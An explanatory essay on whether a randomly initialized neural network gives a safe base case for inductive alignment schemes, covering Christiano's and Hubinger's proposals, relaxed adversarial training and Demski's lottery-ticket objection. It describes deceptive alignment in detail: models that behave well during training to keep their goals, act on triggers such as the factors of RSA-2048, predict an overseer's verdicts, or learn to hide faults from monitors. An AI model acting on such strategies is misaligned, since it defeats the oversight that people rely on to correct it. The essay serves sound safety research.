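# Whether a randomly initialized neural network satisfies a meaningful alignment invariant

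## Random networks and safety arguments by induction

A randomly initialized neural network is an untrained network whose weights were drawn from a random distribution. Nearly every modern AI system, including language models, begins as one. Such a network can do almost nothing, and some proposals for building safe AI rely on that fact. These proposals depend on finding an invariant, a property that holds at the start of a process and that every step preserves. The inductive argument is that the network is acceptable before training and each training step keeps it acceptable, so the finished network is acceptable.

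Researchers disagree about whether a random network gives this argument a useful base case. Some hold that a random network is safe and that the argument requires nothing more of it. Others suspect that a large random network may already contain something dangerous that training would only have to bring out. A third group accepts that the random network is safe but considers this uninformative, arguing that "this network never misuses its abilities" is vacuously true of a network without abilities.

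### What a random network does

A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and turns each into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then mixes information between positions and transforms each position separately. Finally, a readout gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

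Before training, engineers have no good values for the weights, so they typically draw each one independently from a narrow bell curve centered on zero. A number called the seed fixes the draw, so a different seed gives a different network. Randomness makes the units in a layer differ. If all their weights started out equal, they would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and stay identical throughout training.

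A training step runs a batch of text through the network, measures how badly it did, and changes every weight a little. For a language model the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Calculus supplies the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the optimizer moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In its simplest form the rule is

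θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

with θ for the weights, L for the loss on the batch and η for the size of the step. If the network starts out giving all V tokens of its vocabulary the same probability, the first step pushes up the logit of the token that came next with a force of 1 − 1/V and pushes every other logit down with a force of 1/V. Nothing in this rule concerns safety unless someone writes a term for safety into the loss.

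If an untrained network has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and spreads its probability evenly, its loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Practitioners use this kind of figure to check their code, and *bias initialization* (2023) quotes Andrej Karpathy's advice to verify that the loss of a fresh network with n possible answers starts at −log(1/n). The probability that the network writes one particular text of 20 tokens, about a sentence, is (1/50,000)²⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁹⁴. Even if a dangerous sentence had a trillion trillion equally dangerous wordings of the same length, the chance of getting any of them would be only about 10⁻⁷⁰.

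Real random networks give tokens only roughly equal probabilities, and how close they come to equal depends on the scale of the initial weights. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, calculate the effect on the loss. If the logits scatter around zero with variance s², each token's probability is 1/V times a random factor that averages one, and the expected loss becomes ln V + s²/2. The variance s² grows with the network's width and the variance of the readout weights. For a width of 768 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, common values in small models, s² is 0.31. The loss then starts near 10.97 instead of 10.82, and the typical probability of the 20-token text drops from 10⁻⁹⁴ to about 10⁻⁹⁵. Schaeffer and Koyejo also consider μP, a recipe for choosing the scales so that settings tuned on a small model carry over to a large one. Under μP, the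 probabilities become more even as networks widen. In their example, s² falls from 0.1 at width 256 to 0.0063 at width 4,096. Setting the readout weights to zero makes the probabilities exactly equal.

*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), a study of how language models learn, examined the first saved checkpoint of a model with 125 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Across 71 verbs, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions averaged 8.857 nats, which is 98.3 percent of the maximum of 9.011. The first checkpoint may already include a little training, but the shortfall of 0.154 nats matches s²/2 at width 768 and standard deviation 0.02, so any such training had probably changed little.

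The figure of 10⁻⁹⁴ also assumes that the text comes from sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, even when the distribution is nearly flat. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed 10,000 random token sequences to each of several untrained transformers and recorded which token ranked first. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights, one token ranked first on up to 10.2 percent of the inputs, compared with 0.002 percent for an even spread, and a different seed favoured a different token. The effect was faint in a small LLaMA-style network, at below 0.1 percent.

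Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one continuation with probability 1. That continuation is still gibberish, because the random seed determined it before the network had learned from any text. A lopsided ranking also doesn't imply that the probabilities are lopsided. When s² is 0.31, the most likely of 50,000 tokens has about nine times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution, which is still less than 1 in 5,000.

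### The three lines of the induction

Written out, the argument runs:

1. **Base case.** The property holds of the network before training.
2. **Inductive step.** If the property holds before a training step, it holds after it.
3. **Link to safety.** Any network with the property is safe.

The first two lines imply that the property holds after any number of steps, and the third turns this into a conclusion about the finished network. Computer scientists prove programs correct in the same way, by finding a condition that is true when a loop begins and remains true after each pass through it.

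The hard part is choosing the property, because the requirements conflict. It has to be weak enough for a random network to have, strong enough to rule out catastrophe in a very capable successor, and of a kind that gradient descent preserves. "The loss is above 10 nats" is true of a random network, and a language model that predicts so badly poses little threat, but training is meant to lower the loss and brings it below 10 nats early in the run. "Every weight is a finite number" is true at the start and stays true through every step of a stable run, but it has no bearing on safety. "The network helps people find and fix its faults" would do a lot for safety, but a random network does not help anyone.

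### Christiano's induction from a human overseer

The idea entered alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, in March 2017. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed training a sequence of increasingly capable agents by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, and argued by induction that every agent in the sequence would be benign. He called an agent benign if it optimizes in accordance with our preferences. He did not mention random weights.

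The sequence starts with a person, H, who is benign, expert and slow. H's judgements define a reward used to train a machine agent, A, which is less capable than H but much faster. With an hour to think and thousands of calls to A, H should make better decisions than A does. This combination of H and A, written Hᴬ, then becomes the overseer, meaning the judge of the agent in training. Hᴬ trains a stronger agent, and the cycle repeats.

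The induction depends on two conditional claims. The first is that if the overseer is benign and the training is robust, so that the agent stays benign on inputs unlike those it trained on, the new agent is benign. The second is that if the agent is benign and the method of combining it with a human introduces no new preferences, the combination is also benign. Christiano acknowledged that neither claim had been stated formally and that, if each agent is benign only with high probability, the chance of failure might grow exponentially along the chain. He still thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents of state-of-the-art ability.

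The base case here is a human expert, a much more substantial starting point than a network with random weights. Random weights appear only within a link of the chain. Between H and A, an engineer initializes a network and trains it, and the word "robust" has to cover that entire process. Christiano also described a collapsed version, closer to ordinary practice, in which a single agent helps define its own reward while it is being trained. This can be read as a sequence in which the agent at each moment oversees the agent at the next, and each begins with the weights of the last. The links are then far shorter, and if the agent has had no earlier training, the first machine in the chain is a random network. Christiano pointed out that an agent that helps define its own reward could manipulate it to reward further manipulation. The remedies were for H to work without the agent's help some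 of the time, or to consult an older copy of it.

Christiano acknowledged three months later, in *Corrigibility* (2017), that "benign" is an imprecise term on which to base a proof. In that essay's broad sense, a corrigible system helps people work out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. Christiano wrote that corrigibility makes it coherent to talk of preserving benignity "as an inductive invariant", and that the earlier arguments should have been about corrigibility. His reason was that corrigibility forms a basin of attraction, a region from which a process tends to move toward the same outcome despite small errors.

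### Acceptability

An induction that begins with random weights needs a weaker property than corrigibility. Christiano proposed acceptability, which Evan Hubinger describes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Christiano defines acceptability by two conditions. First, we can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder.

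Acceptability is therefore a minimum standard, which a model meets by never behaving in a way that counts as catastrophic. Ordinary training for performance then makes the model useful. Hubinger adds that honest mistakes are acceptable, "as is just failing to do anything interesting at all". A random network that outputs noise into a text box is acceptable for that last reason alone. Hubinger later made this a separate requirement, the safe initialization condition, under which training must never begin with a catastrophic model.

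One reason to argue by induction rather than simply test the finished model is that good behaviour alone guarantees little, as a calculation by Hubinger shows. Suppose that a model behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed but unknown probability, that all values of this probability seem equally likely beforehand, and that the model has behaved acceptably on all m steps of training. The probability of at least one unacceptable act during n steps of deployment is then n/(m + n + 1). If deployment lasts as long as training, this is about one half. Reducing it to one in a thousand requires training to last about a thousand times as long as deployment. Hubinger regards the assumption of equal likelihood as conservative, so the true risk could be much lower. But the calculation also assumes that inputs in deployment are just like those in training, which is optimistic.

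### Relaxed adversarial training

Adversarial training improves on waiting for failures by searching for them. A second system, the adversary, looks for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and training then penalizes the misbehaviour. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) tried this on a deliberately simple task, in which a language model had to continue a story without injuring any of the characters. A classifier screened the continuations, and various attacks were used to find injurious ones that it would let through. Training the classifier on these made it more robust to similar attacks.

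The method covers only inputs that the adversary can produce. Christiano's standard example of an input it does not cover uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number (617 digits) that is the product of two primes. In this example, a model scans its input for the two primes, behaves badly if it finds them and behaves perfectly otherwise. Recognizing the primes takes a single multiplication, but nobody knows how to find them with existing computers. The unofficial tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on December 1, 2026, with a public factoring record of 896 bits. Germany's cybersecurity agency was then reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but there was no public evidence for it (Paganini, 2026, *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*).

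An adversary could understand this model completely and still be unable to write down the input that triggers it. The model might still encounter that input if someone one day publishes the factors. The example is contrived, but Hubinger points to a large family of more ordinary triggers that are also easier to recognize than to produce. For example, a model whose training data includes a lot of web text could use the date as its trigger.

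Relaxed adversarial training is Christiano's way around the obstacle: the adversary may describe the bad input without constructing it. In Hubinger's version, one round goes like this:

1. The adversary proposes a pseudo-input α, a description such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. A judge estimates P(α), the probability that an input in deployment will fit the description, and P(bad | α), the probability that the model will behave unacceptably on an input that does. Since the judge cannot run the model on an input that nobody has, it must examine the model's insides and reason about what the model would do.
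3. The product P(α) × P(bad | α), for the worst description the adversary can find, becomes a penalty in the loss.
4. The optimizer changes the weights so as to lower the ordinary loss and the penalty together.

If the judge gives the factors a 1 percent chance of turning up and is 90 percent sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.009. Christiano's original version did not include P(α) and needed a rule against unfair descriptions. The rule allowed "an input that contains X" but not a description like "whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone", because that might count against almost any model. Hubinger's multiplication makes most of that rule unnecessary, since such a description adds almost no penalty if almost no real input fits it. However, the judge needs to understand deployment well and the model's internals very well. Hubinger concludes that the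 approach is unlikely to work without a way to make models transparent enough for this.

In this scheme, the judge is the model itself with some amplification. In the simplest case, it is a human who can consult the model while answering the question. The argument needs induction because an unacceptable model makes an untrustworthy judge, so the check on each version is reliable only if the version doing the checking is acceptable. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem and observes that the guarantee has to hold only for models that could arise during training. The procedure may fail on a bad enough model if training would never produce it.

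One implementation saves the old versions of the model. A trusted earlier model runs a binary search through them to find where unacceptable behaviour began, and training restarts from just before that point. Searching a million versions takes about twenty steps. The search needs a good model at the early end of the history, but in a run from scratch the earliest version is the random network. That network can't judge anything, so people do the judging at that stage, and Hubinger thinks that having humans in the loop, at least at the beginning, is likely to be critical.

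### Deceptive alignment

The RSA-2048 model is an exaggerated example of deceptive alignment, a failure that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) had described earlier in 2019. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal from the one it is being trained to pursue, and it understands that gradient descent alters whatever in the model leads to a high loss. It therefore behaves well during training to keep its goal from being rewritten, and has a reason to act on that goal afterwards.

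The calculation about m steps of training and n steps of deployment does not apply to such a model, because the model does not fail at a fixed rate. It checks for signs that training is over, so one would expect it to have a long record without failures. Hubinger also considers a model that has learned to predict the judge's verdicts and misbehaves only where it predicts that the judge will see nothing wrong. To deceive in this way, a model has to represent that it is in training, what the training rewards, and what would happen to its goal if it performed badly.

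## The view that a random start is safe and that this is enough

The fullest case for this view comes from a research agenda that Hubinger wrote around 2020 and released, unfinished, in 2022. Hubinger doubted that anyone could reliably catch a deceptively aligned model once it existed, because such a model works against the people inspecting it. He therefore looked for a condition that a model would have to lose before it could become deceptive. Training begins with a weak model that is not deceptive. To keep a deceptive model from ever arising, an overseer with tools for examining the model's internals steers training away from any version that has lost the condition.

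The argument only requires the random network to be harmless, and the difficult part is setting the rules for every later step.

### Three predicates

Hubinger defines three yes-or-no properties of a model M:

- S(M): the model is not catastrophic, meaning that it avoids whatever the scheme is supposed to prevent, such as deception.
- A(M): the model satisfies the acceptability predicate, a checkable condition that the designers pick because it rules out catastrophic models.
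- O_A(M): the overseer judges that the model satisfies A. The overseer may be a person working with a model's help, or just engineers with interpretability tools.

S is deliberately weak. It is close to what Hubinger called acceptable in a 2019 post, so a network that writes noise into a text box satisfies it.

The invariant is usually stricter than the absence of deception. Hubinger's standard example is myopia, in which a model optimizes only its current output and not the consequences of that output. A deceptively aligned model behaves well now so that it can pursue a goal later, and myopia gives no reason for doing that.

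Two conditions connect the predicates. In the notation below, ∀M means "for every model M", → means "implies" and ∧ means "and".

Basic acceptability condition: ∀M, A(M) → S(M)

Basic oversight condition: ∀M, S(M) ∧ O_A(M) → A(M)

Under the basic acceptability condition, any model that satisfies the predicate is harmless. This condition concerns only the predicate, so it could hold even if nobody knew how to check whether a model satisfies it. Under the basic oversight condition, any harmless model that passes the overseer's check satisfies the predicate. Hubinger deliberately left catastrophic models out of this second condition because a clever deceptive model might fool any overseer, and a scheme that required an overseer no model could fool would probably be impossible to carry out.

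Three yes-or-no properties allow eight combinations. The two conditions eliminate three of them, and Hubinger names the other five.

| S | A | O_A | What the combination is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | effective model space |
| yes | yes | no | overseer-disallowed space, part of the buffer zone |
| yes | no | no | acceptability-disallowed space, part of the buffer zone |
| yes | no | yes | impossible under the basic oversight condition |
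| no | no | no | detectable catastrophic space, part of the danger zone |
| no | no | yes | undetectable catastrophic space, part of the danger zone |
| no | yes | yes or no | two combinations, both impossible under the basic acceptability condition |

The buffer zone therefore contains harmless models that fail the predicate, the overseer's check, or both. The danger zone contains every catastrophic model, including those the overseer would catch.

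### The induction

Hubinger makes no assumptions about what training does to a model in the danger zone, so training must never enter it. Three further conditions are meant to guarantee this:

1. Safe initialization condition: training never begins in the danger zone.
2. Buffer condition: no single training step leads from the effective model space into the danger zone.
3. Oversight gradient condition: inside the buffer zone, every training step takes the model further from the danger zone.

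Let Mₜ be the model after t training steps. The safe initialization condition gives S(M₀). If S(Mₜ) holds for some t, then by the table Mₜ lies in either the effective model space or the buffer zone. In the effective model space, the buffer condition keeps Mₜ₊₁ out of the danger zone. In the buffer zone, the oversight gradient condition makes Mₜ₊₁ further from the danger zone than Mₜ was. A model inside the danger zone is at distance zero from it, so Mₜ₊₁ must be outside. S(Mₜ₊₁) therefore holds in both cases, and by induction S holds at every step.

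The logic is sound, so a critic has to dispute the conditions. The invariant is S, and predicate A only defines the buffer zone and what the overseer should look for. A finished model could be in the buffer zone, failing A, and still be harmless.

An extra term in the loss, −P(A(M)), pushes the model away from danger, where P(A(M)) is the overseer's probability that the model M satisfies the predicate A. If training makes the model less myopic and this probability drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the term rises from −0.95 to −0.60, and the optimizer acts to reduce it. Without the basic oversight condition, a harmless model could fail the predicate while the overseer still approved of it, and the extra term would not push it back.

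Hubinger concedes that the conditions are idealized. Gradient descent estimates its direction from a small batch of data, so no real run will move away from danger at every step, and the hope is to come very close. How close a run must come depends on its length. If each step in the buffer zone had a one-in-a-million chance of leading into the danger zone, a run with 500,000 such steps would have a 39 percent chance of entering it at least once. Overseers probably can't check every step either. If they check only every N steps, the effective model space has to be at least N steps from danger instead of one.

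### Routes into the danger zone

The buffer condition rules out any step that carries a model straight from the effective model space into the undetectable catastrophic space. O_A holds before and after such a step, so the overseer sees no reason to act. Hubinger thinks the condition could fail after seeming to hold for a long time. For example, early in training the overseer might catch the model each time it starts to deceive, because the model is bad at hiding it. Later, when the model is more competent, it might start to deceive again and hide this well from the outset.

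Training might also pass through the detectable catastrophic space on its way to the undetectable one. The overseer would see a problem, and the optimizer would then move the weights in whatever direction most improves the overseer's verdict. For a model that is deceiving clumsily, the easiest improvement may be to deceive better, which would look to the overseer like a repair.

That possibility is why Hubinger counts detectable deception as part of the danger zone and opposes checking for deception directly. Passing such a check also shows only that the model isn't deceptive yet. Hubinger also cites Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This seems the weakest of the reasons, because a network that takes inputs of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs. In principle someone could test them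 all, though in practice there are far too many.

A third route leads from the buffer zone into the danger zone when the oversight gradient points the wrong way. Hubinger is more hopeful about preventing this, because models in the buffer zone aren't deceptive or working against the overseer. One reader of the 2019 post objected that training on the overseer's verdict could still teach a model merely to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that this would be ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns a signal's quirks instead of what the signal is meant to measure. Hubinger expected that problem to be solvable if the model wasn't actively trying to trick anyone.

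A wider buffer zone gives the overseer more time to react, but it also excludes more harmless models, some of which may be very capable. Hubinger therefore adds two conditions about competitiveness. The best model in the effective model space must not be much worse than the best harmless model overall, and the extra term in the loss must not make training much harder. These conditions rule out a predicate that only very ignorant networks could satisfy, which might keep training far from danger but would exclude every useful model.

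### What the base case has to supply

The base case is only S(M₀), without A or O_A, so a random network may start in the effective model space or anywhere in the buffer zone. If it starts in the buffer zone, the oversight gradient condition applies from the first step.

This eases the conflict between the requirements for an invariant. The property "the network helps people find and fix its faults" fails as an invariant because it is false of a random network, but it could still serve as A. The random network would then start in the acceptability-disallowed space, which the scheme permits, and the overseer's term in the loss would push it toward being helpful as it gained abilities.

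For the same reason, Hubinger treats safe initialization as independent of the predicate and doesn't list it among the requirements for a good predicate. Replacing myopia with corrigibility would move the boundary between the effective model space and the buffer zone without changing which models are catastrophic, so the same argument that random networks are safe would still apply.

A defender can add that base cases are often trivial. A proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can start at n = 0, where the sum has no terms and equals zero. That fact doesn't help calculate the sum for n = 100, but the proof is valid because the inductive step covers every n. Similarly, Hubinger's buffer and oversight gradient conditions have to hold for a very capable model as well as a barely trained one, which makes them much harder to establish than any property of the random start.

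Hubinger thinks a random network satisfies S because a deceptive model needs to understand the training process it is in, and that understanding is very unlikely to exist before training. A random number generator draws the weights without access to the training data, the loss function or the engineers' plans, so the weights could match facts about any of these only by luck. Hubinger considered whether a random network might already contain a deceptive subnetwork, as some lottery ticket results could suggest, but found it improbable even if the basic structure of one were present.

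In the agenda, Hubinger thinks it "pretty likely" that random initializations are safe, at least if deception is the main worry. Other dangers may depend on what the outputs control. S can hold for a random network that only produces text and fail for the same network when it operates a crane, because random text is harmless and random commands to heavy machinery are not.

Hubinger also describes a common case where the argument doesn't apply. Engineers often train a language model to predict text, then try to make it safe by fine-tuning it on human feedback. If oversight starts only at the fine-tuning stage, M₀ is a trained language model. Its training text may have included a great deal about how people train AI systems, so the argument from ignorance no longer applies. The defender must either begin oversight with the random network or find another reason to think the trained model is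 safe.

Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training purely on prediction should produce a predictor rather than an agent with goals of its own, and that this has remained true as models have grown. Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this first stage at 5 to 10 percent at the start of 2024, and at 1 to 5 percent by late 2025. This supports the claim that fine-tuning starts from a safe initialization, but the argument is based on what prediction training tends to produce, not on the harmlessness of random weights.

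### Who oversees the first model

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* distinguishes two problems that arise because the model under training is also part of the overseer. The recursion problem is how to keep the overseer from behaving unacceptably when the model it is built from is unacceptable. The oversight problem is how even an acceptable overseer could turn an unacceptable model into an acceptable one.

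In Hubinger's answer to the recursion problem, a trusted older version must run a binary search over the newer versions before any of them can deceive it. Let Amp(Mᵢ) be the overseer built from a version Mᵢ that people trust, and let r be the smallest number of further steps after which a new version could deceive Amp(Mᵢ). The check then happens at step i + r − 1, the last step at which Amp(Mᵢ) is still reliable. If r is 1,000, there are 999 newer versions to search.

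A model may become unacceptable in far fewer than r steps, and the procedure allows for this as long as Amp(Mᵢ) can still detect the fault. The guarantee also only has to hold along paths that training could take, so a model that would defeat Amp(Mᵢ) is not a problem if training can't reach it within r steps.

In practice nobody knows r, and people who overestimate it will check too late. The search also assumes that a fault persists once it has entered. If a fault disappears and returns, a binary search can test a clean version in between and then continue in the wrong half of the history.

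The previous version may also share the new version's fault. A reader of a later overview by Hubinger described how this could happen. A model realizes that its goals differ from those of the people training it, and it decides to hide this. When those people ask the previous version to examine it, the previous version realizes the same thing about its own goals and makes the same decision. Until then, it had not deceived anyone only because it had not realized that it had a reason to.

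The 2019 post describes a similar case, called suboptimality alignment, in which a model seems aligned only because of a gap in its knowledge or reasoning. With more information or more time to think, it would become deceptive. Hubinger therefore wants the overseer to verify that a model will remain acceptable in whatever situations it meets. This is another reason to check for a condition such as myopia instead of the absence of deception, since a truly myopic model could learn everything about its training and still have no long-term goal to protect.

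Amp(M₀), the first overseer in the chain, is a person who can consult a source of noise, and is no better than a person working alone. It is more capable and more aligned than the model only because of the person.

The scheme therefore uses two parallel inductions. One carries harmlessness from each version of the model to the next and can start from random weights. The other carries trust from each overseer to the next and starts with people, as in Christiano's 2017 proposal.

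People can manage the first checks because the model is weakest at the start. A network that can't form a sentence won't persuade an engineer of anything, so r should be large at first and checks can be rare. Checking every 5,000 steps in a run of 500,000 would mean 100 checks. The handover is harder, because by the time the model could deceive people working alone, they need help from an earlier version that they had good reason to trust while they could still judge it themselves.

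### Acceptable and verifiably acceptable

The 2019 post also creates a problem for its own starting point. Its overseer is highly uncertain about any model by default, and should remain so unless the model is transparent enough that the overseer would have noticed any unacceptable behaviour, so an opaque model can't pass just because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

This caution protects the scheme against bad models, because a model fails unless the overseer is confident that it is good. The overseer doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad. But a good model also fails if the overseer can't be confident about it. Hubinger's most critical requirement is therefore that an acceptable model exists that is not too hard to find and is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident about it.

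A random network is acceptable and about as easy to find as a model can be, but it is not transparent in the relevant sense. Interpretability tools are used to find parts of a network that do something recognizable, such as storing a fact or pursuing an objective, and training has not yet produced any. The weights look like noise and may well be noise, but an overseer can't be confident of that from inspection alone without knowing that a dangerous mechanism could not look the same.

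Hubinger expects an acceptable model to help with verification by trying to make itself transparent. That may be true of a capable model that cares about being understood. But a random network is acceptable only because it does nothing of interest, and it has no tendency to make itself transparent. So it can be acceptable without being verifiably acceptable. In the terms of the 2020 agenda, S(M₀) holds but O_A(M₀) probably fails.

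A defender's first answer is that this failure is allowed, because the induction needs S(M₀) and not O_A(M₀). A harmless network that the overseer won't approve starts in the buffer zone. This would be a problem only if people refused to train any model the overseer had not approved, because then training could never begin. Hubinger's scheme adds the overseer's doubt to the loss as a penalty, so an unapproved model can still be trained.

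This answer depends heavily on the oversight gradient condition. If the overseer is equally unsure about every nearly random network, the probability it assigns barely changes when the weights do, and the gradient of the penalty is close to zero. The ordinary loss then determines where the first steps lead. Those steps mostly teach the network simple things, such as which tokens are common, and they seem unlikely to lead toward danger. But the condition requires each step in the buffer zone to lead away from danger, and a penalty with a near-zero gradient can't ensure that.

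The defender may also point to evidence other than inspection. Engineers know exactly how they made the random network, and they can reason about the distribution they drew it from. Almost no network from that distribution will produce a meaningful sentence when sampled, let alone contain a working model of its own training. A judge who accepts this can be confident about M₀ without understanding its weights. The argument establishes S, which is all that the base case needs. But it stops applying soon after training begins, because training changes the weights in response to data, and nobody can describe the resulting distribution nearly as well.

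Another possibility is to build some transparency into the architecture, which is in place before the first training step. The 2019 post distinguishes this from transparency by inspection, which would reveal little in a random network, and transparency by training, which has not yet had any effect. Hubinger suggests, for example, giving a model separate parts for representing the world and for searching over possible actions. An overseer would then at least know where to look as abilities developed. It would still have to check that the division held during training, since a part intended to hold facts about the world might also learn to plan.

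Finally, the defender could delay serious oversight a little, until the network has learned enough to be interpretable but not enough to deceive. This may be the most practical answer, but it changes the base case from a claim about the random start to a claim about an early checkpoint. The defender would then have to show that there is a period when the model is already interpretable and still harmless.

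### How Hubinger's views have changed

By the time the agenda appeared in 2022, Hubinger had moved away from parts of it. Hubinger now thought that understanding myopia was less important than improving interpretability in general, and that large language models already seemed to have the right kind of myopia. Hubinger also no longer thought that studying paths through the space of models was necessarily a good way to understand what training tends to produce. This affects the core of the scheme, because the buffer and oversight gradient conditions both describe where a training step can lead. Hubinger now preferred training stories, which explain what kind of model a training process should produce and why.

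In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of training and the source of most of the existential risk from AI. This is compatible with the claim that a random network is safe. If training tends toward deception when nobody prevents it, a network can start out safe and still be deceptive once trained, so the safety of the finished model depends on the training steps in between.

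In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger considers current models "pretty well aligned" and thinks the main danger comes late in training. In 2025, Hubinger's greatest concern was still extensive reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In early 2024, Hubinger had given this a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic.

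Parts of the older scheme remain in the essay's recommendations. Hubinger wants to use interpretability to watch for misalignment during training and to leave as much buffer as possible around the training goal. Alignment should be a stable basin of attraction, so that a push in the wrong direction doesn't move the model out of it. This buffer protects a character that the model has already learned, which a random network doesn't have.

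One reader of the essay proposed a different induction, in which each aligned model helps to align the next, slightly more capable one. The reader said the base case is known to hold because Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, is aligned. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, but added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to review its models and catch problems. This induction starts with a model that is much more than harmless, because it can do some of the overseeing. It also needs much better evidence for its base case, since a capable model might be hiding something.

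In 2025 Anthropic described a similar approach called Bumpers, in which developers who see substantial warning signs of misalignment return to an earlier stage and try again. The hypothesis is that the signs will stop after fairly few attempts and that the resulting model will then very likely be aligned. Anthropic wrote that it was not certain of this. One reason for doubt, from Hubinger's older argument, is that warning signs can also stop because a model has become better at hiding its faults.

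In September 2026, Stanciuc reported on Jacob Coxon's resignation in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

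## The view that a random network may already contain something dangerous

Hubinger's induction can start from random weights only if a random network lies outside the danger zone. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that this assumption needs more defence than it usually gets. According to some theories of learning, training mainly selects among candidates that are already in the network at initialization. If some of those candidates are deceptive, the network contains deception before any scheme for preventing it begins.

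### Demski's argument

Let T be the training that engineers actually carry out. The argument then has four steps:

1. Someone clever enough could design a second training regime, T′. It would teach the same network to behave exactly or nearly as it should on all of T's examples, and to behave badly on certain other inputs.
2. Training works by finding a suitable subnetwork that the random network already contains.
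3. The subnetwork that T′ would find is therefore in the random network even if nobody ever runs T′.
4. This subnetwork performs as well on T as a harmless one, so training on T has no reason to reject it and may end up with it.

Engineers who ran only T could then face a treacherous turn, in which a system seems aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour.

The first step is the easiest to support, because attackers can already do something similar by poisoning training data. Suppose an attacker takes the training set T of a sign-reading network and creates T′ by adding pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limit signs. The network trained on T′ reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads any stop sign that has the sticker.

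How alarming the conclusion is depends on what T′ could train the network to do. A network that misreads stickered signs has a hidden fault, but it isn't deceptively aligned in Hubinger's sense, because it has no goal and no representation of the fact that it is being trained. Demski often uses "deception" more loosely, for any system with knowledge that its output doesn't show. For example, GPT-3, a 2020 language model, continues a misspelled prompt with more misspellings although it can spell correctly. The argument shows that the random network contains a deceptive agent only if some T′ could train the network into one. That may be possible for a very large network but is surely impossible for a small one.

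Demski first devised the argument as an objection to one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly. The mere existence of T′ didn't seem like enough reason to expect training on T to produce a treacherous turn. By the time of writing, Demski was less sure.

Demski went on to defend a more modest claim than "random networks are dangerous", which is that alignment proposals relying on a basin of attraction have to address the base case explicitly. They have to show that training starts in a good basin, or at least outside a bad one, and that it then stays there. Most proposals concentrate on the second step and may assume for the first that random networks are not actively deceptive.

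The problem is clearest under what Demski calls the ensemble learning hypothesis, the idea that a big network is in effect a large collection of hypotheses and that learning sorts through them for a good one. A network that could learn either deceptive or honest behaviour would contain both as hypotheses from the start, so a training method that works only while no deception is present could never begin. Demski admitted that this version of the argument was a bit sloppy.

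This view depends on whether training selects from what is already in the network or builds something new. A comment on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review of the research, gives Solomonoff induction as a pure case of selection. This idealized method of prediction starts with every possible program and gives more weight to those that predict the data, so any program that amounts to a deceptive agent is there from the beginning. Biological evolution, by contrast, took a very long time to build anything that pursued goals. Most of the evidence about which of these gradient descent resembles comes from work on lottery tickets, a name that now covers claims of very different strength.

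### Subnetworks that train well

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made the original claim. A subnetwork is what remains of a network after someone sets some of its weights to zero, so a network with n weights has 2ⁿ subnetworks. The hypothesis is that a random network contains at least one subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its original random weights, to match the accuracy of the full network in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket. They looked for winning tickets as follows:

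1. Train the full network.
2. Remove the weights that ended up smallest in magnitude.
3. Return the remaining weights to the random values they had before training.
4. Train the reduced network, and go back to the second step to remove more.

One test used LeNet-300-100, a small network with about 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network reached higher accuracy in fewer training steps with 21.1 percent of its weights than with all of them. With 3.6 percent, or about 9,600 weights, it did almost as well as the full network. As a control, Frankle and Carbin gave the same subnetworks new random weights. The subnetworks then learned more slowly and generalized worse, so their original starting values had helped.

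Before its own training, a winning ticket of this kind performs poorly and differs from other subnetworks only in how easily it learns, so none of this shows that the random network already contains a digit recognizer. Demski's argument requires a subnetwork that already has the bad behaviour, or at least one that would acquire it when trained on T.

Frankle and Carbin also proposed a stronger claim, the lottery ticket conjecture, which they said they had not tested. It holds that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. Their experiment shows that a subnetwork could have learned the task alone, but not that the full network learned the task by using that subnetwork, or that the weights changed in the same way in both runs. Even if the conjecture is true, much still has to be built during training, because gradient descent has to train the subset it finds.

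A popular summary makes the even stronger claim that one subnetwork of the random network is already decent at the task, and that training strengthens it and weakens the others. That would support Demski's second step much better, but Frankle and Carbin's results don't imply it.

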